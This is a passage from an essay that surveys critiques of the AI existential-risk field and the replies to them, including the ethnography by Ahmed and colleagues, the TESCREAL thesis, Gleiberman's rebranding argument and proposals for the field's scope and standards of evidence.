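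GPI's closure may have been a greater loss in this respect, because it paid people to criticise the ideas it studied. One of its philosophers, David Thorstad, published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion. In another paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad asked whether a high risk of extinction makes it more important to reduce that risk.

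In the simplest version of the calculation, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one, with a total value of v/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of that future by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, the value of one century.

The answer is the same whether the risk is 1% a century or 20%. A higher risk makes this century's danger more urgent, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards. The enormous benefits that Bostrom described therefore depend on later centuries being much safer. Many people who worry about AI expect this because they think a well-designed superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. The promise of safe AI is thus an important part of the case for worrying about extinction, and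 Thorstad's argument gives sceptics a specific assumption to challenge.

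## What ethnographers and historians conclude, and the replies

In April 2024, the month Oxford closed FHI, the online journal *First Monday* published a special issue on AI and power. Critics of the field now regularly cite two papers from that issue: an ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, and an essay by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the field to eugenics.

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed the special issue's editors, who had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too sweeping. The contributors helped review one another's work. Sympathetic colleagues are less likely to press the hardest objections, and the same concern applies to Bostrom's 2002 article, which appeared in a journal he had helped to found.

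### One community or several?

Ahmed had known people who worried that AI could cause human extinction since her doctoral years at Berkeley, where they were a close group on the edge of academia. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to make them much more influential. So Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began with the people his FTX Future Fund had supported, as she explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. They also studied web forums and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, and interviewed people in the field.

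The team looked at four activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. They concluded that these activities sustain a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. To show how someone might enter it, they imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job at a technology company to help reduce the risk, and keeps learning about safety from papers on the forums.

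Career advice is an important part of this process. 80,000 Hours ranked problems by how important, tractable and neglected they were, and AI safety ranked highly partly because few people worked on it. Ahmed points out that it is no longer neglected. By the charity's method, that should make each extra recruit less valuable, unless the problem has become more important or tractable.

Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links with effective altruism. Some computer science professors had used FTX money to take a term off teaching, and thought of it as just another grant. The advice to hide the links deserves criticism, because readers cannot allow for an interest they don't know about.

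The claim that there is one community is less secure. A study that starts with one donor's grants will mostly find people that donor's network already knew. It would probably miss an engineer who makes software more reliable and has never met an effective altruist. Ahmed's interviews also suggest a mixed group. Most of the people she spoke to were earnest, but some were not effective altruists or longtermists, and others wore the movement's merchandise and told her they just liked the community.

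Even if there is a single community, its members may be right. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for the atmospheric scientists who pressed for limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and their warnings were sound. The existence of a community also doesn't show how much power it has. Frazier (2024) makes that distinction in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* when discussing the US Senate's AI roadmap, which put innovation first but had a section on guarding against risks.

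Ahmed does not dismiss everything the community does. She agreed with a friend who thought that things could "get really weird really soon", but she wants the field's leaders to say publicly what society would lose if they turned out to be wrong. A Princeton CITP talk notice describes a companion project in which her team studied what alignment researchers did each day and how they could tell whether they were making progress.

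### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, find more variety because they look at a longer period. SJ Beard was a researcher at CSER, and Torres was once a longtermist. They compare researchers' definitions, values, classifications and methods, and divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three waves.

| Wave | Main values | What counts as an existential catastrophe | Typical methods |
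|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | Becoming posthuman and creating as much well-being as possible | Extinction, or failure to reach humanity's technological potential | Tracing each disaster from its cause |
| Longtermist, from about 2009 | Doing the most good over the very long run | Losing a large share of the future's expected value | Expected value, personal probabilities and expert surveys |
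| Global systems, from about 2014 | Several ethical views | Irreversible damage to the systems people depend on, among other definitions | Studying feedback, vulnerability and exposure |

The first two definitions can classify the same event differently. If a worldwide dictatorship oppresses everyone for a long time and then collapses, humanity can still fulfil its potential afterwards, so this may not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed the expected-value definition partly to include such cases.

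The third wave changed the questions more. Tracing a disaster from its cause works well for an asteroid, because people can look for the asteroid and try to deflect it. It works less well when a modest shock becomes a catastrophe because food supplies, trade and governments are already fragile. Researchers in this wave also studied "medium-term" risks from AI, while earlier researchers had concentrated on controlling a superintelligence.

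Beard and Torres do not claim that the waves were separate groups or that each replaced the last. The boundary between the first two is especially blurred, since Bostrom was already calculating the value of future lives in 2003. Their history also ends with the kind of research that Beard's own institute favoured, which is a reason to be wary of treating the third wave as the field's natural endpoint. They also date the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, when it was actually founded in 2000.

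Their account of the period before 2002 is the most useful part for tracing the framing. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". In 1983, eight years before the Extropians opened their mailing list, the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in an essay on nuclear war that some 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity survived for another 10 million years. Bostrom later used far larger numbers because he included space settlement and simulated minds, but the idea of counting future lives did not depend on transhumanism.

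However, the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons usually proposed a different remedy. Many wanted a world government, or at least much stronger public control over dangerous technology. Einstein thought only a supranational organisation should have nuclear weapons. Hibbard's call for public regulation was closer to this tradition than the Singularity Institute's plan for a private research team. The Institute's preference for a small technical project is therefore better evidence of the lists' own influence than the calculation of future lives is.

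### Did transhumanists rebrand themselves?

In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at Antwerp, argues that transhumanists turned to safety because it made their project easier to promote, rather than because they had changed their minds. She compared decades of writing by transhumanists and effective altruists. She found that the aims had changed much less than the reasons given for them, and called effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.

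In Gleiberman's account, the Extropians' hostility to government had become an embarrassment by the late 1990s. In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", promise fairness, and support government action to make new technologies safe. Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism".

One branch presented the technologies as a way to save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective way it knew to use a given sum to benefit the greatest number of people. In 2006 the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey argued that more than 100,000 people a day died of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than anything else.

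The other branch emphasised existential risk. Gleiberman thinks this worked better because it was "inoculation", in which advocates admit a weakness in their project before critics can use it against them. People then argue about how to build superintelligence safely and spend less time on whether anyone should build it.

Gleiberman has good evidence that leading figures still wanted the technology. In 2015 Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. Three years later Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable, on an astronomical scale, to AGI wiping everyone out. But both men said so openly, which weakens the claim that they were using a Trojan horse.

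The evidence for a coordinated strategy is weaker. Hughes's document records his recommendations but doesn't show who followed them. Yudkowsky had circulated his Friendly AI draft in April 2001, the year before Hughes wrote, and he kept opposing the regulation that Hughes supported. Hughes, who proposed the strategy, therefore lost the argument that did most to shape early AI safety.

Yudkowsky's later campaign against superintelligence also fits the rebranding account badly. Torres told Hendrix that even the most extreme pessimists still want AGI eventually, once people know how to control it. They may want that, but an enforced ban would stop other people from building AGI.

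Gleiberman also accuses Bostrom of treating remote possibilities as if they were imminent. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had criticised this "if-then" habit in 2007, in which a writer begins with "if this happens" and soon moves on to what governments must do about it. Her example is weaker than the general complaint. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that nobody had good grounds for ruling out superhuman machines within 50 years, and that the possibility deserved "serious attention", but Gleiberman takes him to mean that people should plan as if the machines were coming. Her worry about neglected present problems is reasonable, because officials have limited time, but it loses force as AI improves and superhuman machines become a less remote possibility.

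She qualifies her argument by saying that she shares the concern about dangerous technologies, that effective altruists have diverse views, and that many of them do not fully acknowledge that they are promoting the technologies they fear.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres make a broader claim about seven overlapping movements, for which Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect and welcome a superhuman intelligence. Modern cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind. "Rationalism" here means the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better.

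Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, because people can write safety tests for a system when they know what it is supposed to do.

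*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, makes clear that the thesis is mainly about why companies want AGI. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg knew these ideas before they helped found DeepMind, and Torres says the ideas were their reason for founding it. On this view, the people racing to build superintelligence and those warning against it learned to think about the subject in the same circles.

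That is a plausible claim about DeepMind's founders. But Torres went further and told Hendrix that people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI today if these ideologies had never existed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, already suggested that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. Good was writing about ultraintelligent machines by 1965. So researchers wanted general machine intelligence long before most of the seven movements existed.

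The link with eugenics is clearest for human enhancement. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's work on enhancement belongs to a debate that Huxley helped begin. Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose is much harder to connect to Huxley.

Torres also objects to how some longtermists use the word "humanity". If it includes whatever descendants people create, our species could disappear without "human extinction" occurring. This warning about language is fair, because Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", while many people who support preventing extinction probably assume they are protecting *Homo sapiens*. In Torres's view, avoiding an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense could therefore be a catastrophe for most people.

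The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which was written for a magazine that received money from Open Philanthropy and so is not a neutral source. Brennan accepts that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

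However, shared assumptions do not make the seven a single ideology. Someone can fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan says that Torres often writes as if accepting one of the seven meant accepting them all. Torres did tell Hendrix that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or have never noticed them. The thesis is more convincing as an account of who founded the companies than of what everyone in them believes.

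Brennan also thinks Torres gives too much weight to disturbing thought experiments. Philosophers discuss many cases that nobody would act on, and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", or no longer following an argument when its conclusions become too extreme. Brennan admits that effective altruists find it hard to explain why they stop at one point and not another. Critics have reason to press them on this, because the answer determines how much present harm they would accept for a small chance of a better future.

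Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts: people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and others will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. But Brennan's own example suggests that it does. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says this risk might justify slightly more action for most people, but that longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both groups are given the same facts and differ only in how much they value future lives.

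### The argument from origins

Critics rarely set out the full argument from the field's origins to its present faults. It goes roughly like this:

1. The present framing of AI risk came from the transhumanist lists and the groups that grew out of them.
2. People in those groups had distinctive values, such as faith in technology and distrust of government.
3. A framing keeps its creators' values unless somebody removes them.
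4. Nobody has removed these values.
5. The present framing therefore carries them.

Some people then conclude that the warnings about AI are wrong.

The claim that the framing came from the mailing lists is only partly true. Hostile and friendly historians agree that the worry about runaway machines is older than the lists. The highly critical *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) begins with John von Neumann, who considered and rejected the idea in the mid-1940s, then moves on to Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Vinge. Wang starts with Wiener. The insiders' timeline that lukeprog compiled names several of the same people. Richard Posner also seems to have reached a similar fear without help from the lists.

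The people on the lists also differed in their values. Leitl came to favour a temporary halt to AI research, and Hibbard wanted government regulation, which the Singularity Institute opposed. Gleiberman's own history depends on a split between libertarian transhumanists and those who wanted a larger role for government. A critic therefore needs to name the value and show that the people who created the relevant part of the framing held it.

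Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk passes this test. Grba points out that it puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly but make no major technological progress. Only someone who thinks humanity ought to keep advancing would call the second future a catastrophe. CSER's plainer definition dropped that assumption. The basic argument about a superintelligence with the wrong goal doesn't depend on it, since someone who wants people to stay as they are has as much reason to fear being killed.

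Tainted origins do not make an idea false. Beard and Torres draw a parallel with environmentalism. Two early books on the collapse of civilisation, by William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, combined warnings about soil erosion and pollution with racial prejudice. Rachel Carson later took up some of the same concerns with much better science. Soil erosion was a real problem regardless of Vogt and Osborn's prejudice, although the prejudice did affect whose survival they worried about.

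Looking for suspect motives can also distract critics from the argument itself. Bostrom argues that a machine would seek control because control helps it achieve some other goal, such as making paperclips. Grba says that Bostrom assumes intelligent beings will dominate others because evolution made humans and animals that way, and objects that a program could not make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument requires neither that assumption nor a machine whose ultimate purpose is domination.

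The origins of a claim matter more when people have to rely on somebody's judgement. A reader can check each step in an argument about a machine's goals without knowing anything about the author, but cannot check Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI in the same way. It is therefore reasonable to ask who taught Ord, which possibilities he has spent most time thinking about, and whether people with other backgrounds give similar answers.

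The field's origins can also help explain which questions researchers left out. Beard and Torres say that the first wave's commitments to transhumanism and utilitarianism narrowed its research to a few technological dangers and put off possible allies, though those commitments did not necessarily make its claims false. Torres complained to Hendrix that the literature has almost nothing on what the future should look like from Indigenous, Islamic, feminist or disabled people's perspectives.

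*Whose Safety?* applies this point to the frameworks in which AI companies say when a model has become too dangerous to release without more protection. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and the rules require them to act when a model reaches a listed danger. If anti-Black discrimination is not on the list, no amount of it will trigger the rules. Anyone can check this omission by reading the documents. Showing that the omission comes from transhumanism is harder, because a company may also prefer to list dangers that are distant, easy to test for or unlikely to stop it selling its current product.

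### New proposals for the field

In 2026, researchers were already treating parts of this disputed history as background. *Whose Safety?* and *Studying People to Study AI* both rely on the same sources for it, Ahmed and colleagues and Gebru and Torres, so the two papers' agreement adds little independent evidence.

*Studying People to Study AI* says that AI safety broadened in response to such criticism to include technical governance work and methods from system safety, which studies whole organisations as well as machines. The critics may have encouraged this change, but they cannot have started it, because FHI opened its governance programme in 2017, six years before Gleiberman's paper.

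Others have tried to settle what the field should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice they often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matters because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

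Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would remove the barrier between present and future harms without denying that either is serious. It might not satisfy researchers such as Critch and Krueger, who thought "safety" had already become too broad to draw attention to extinction. A funder who accepts the definition also still faces the hardest decision, which is whether to support a study of biased hiring software or one of deceptive machines. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to compare such projects on their merits, which would depend partly on the disputed value of future lives.

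*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, focuses more on the field's standards of evidence than on its boundaries. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers often need to show that it will not do something, even in rare or hostile conditions. A success rate of 99.9% may be excellent for a translation program but far too low for a system that could kill everyone if it failed once. Navaie proposes eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could use.

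A small pilot study suggests why such rules might help. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. If the ten papers are typical, independent checking is probably uncommon, since the method he used puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 28% of papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

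These results fit Ahmed's view that the community does too little to test its own claims. But Navaie coded all the papers himself and did not compare them with ten papers from another part of AI. Independent checks could be just as rare there, so the problem may not be limited to people who had read Bostrom.

Navaie wants people who examine a claim that an AI system is safe to start by assuming the claim is false. Gleiberman complained that Bostrom had unfairly reversed the burden of proof by asking sceptics to rule superintelligence out. These positions are compatible because they apply to different claims. A company that says its product cannot cause a catastrophe should have to provide evidence, and so should a researcher who seeks public money by arguing that a catastrophe is likely.
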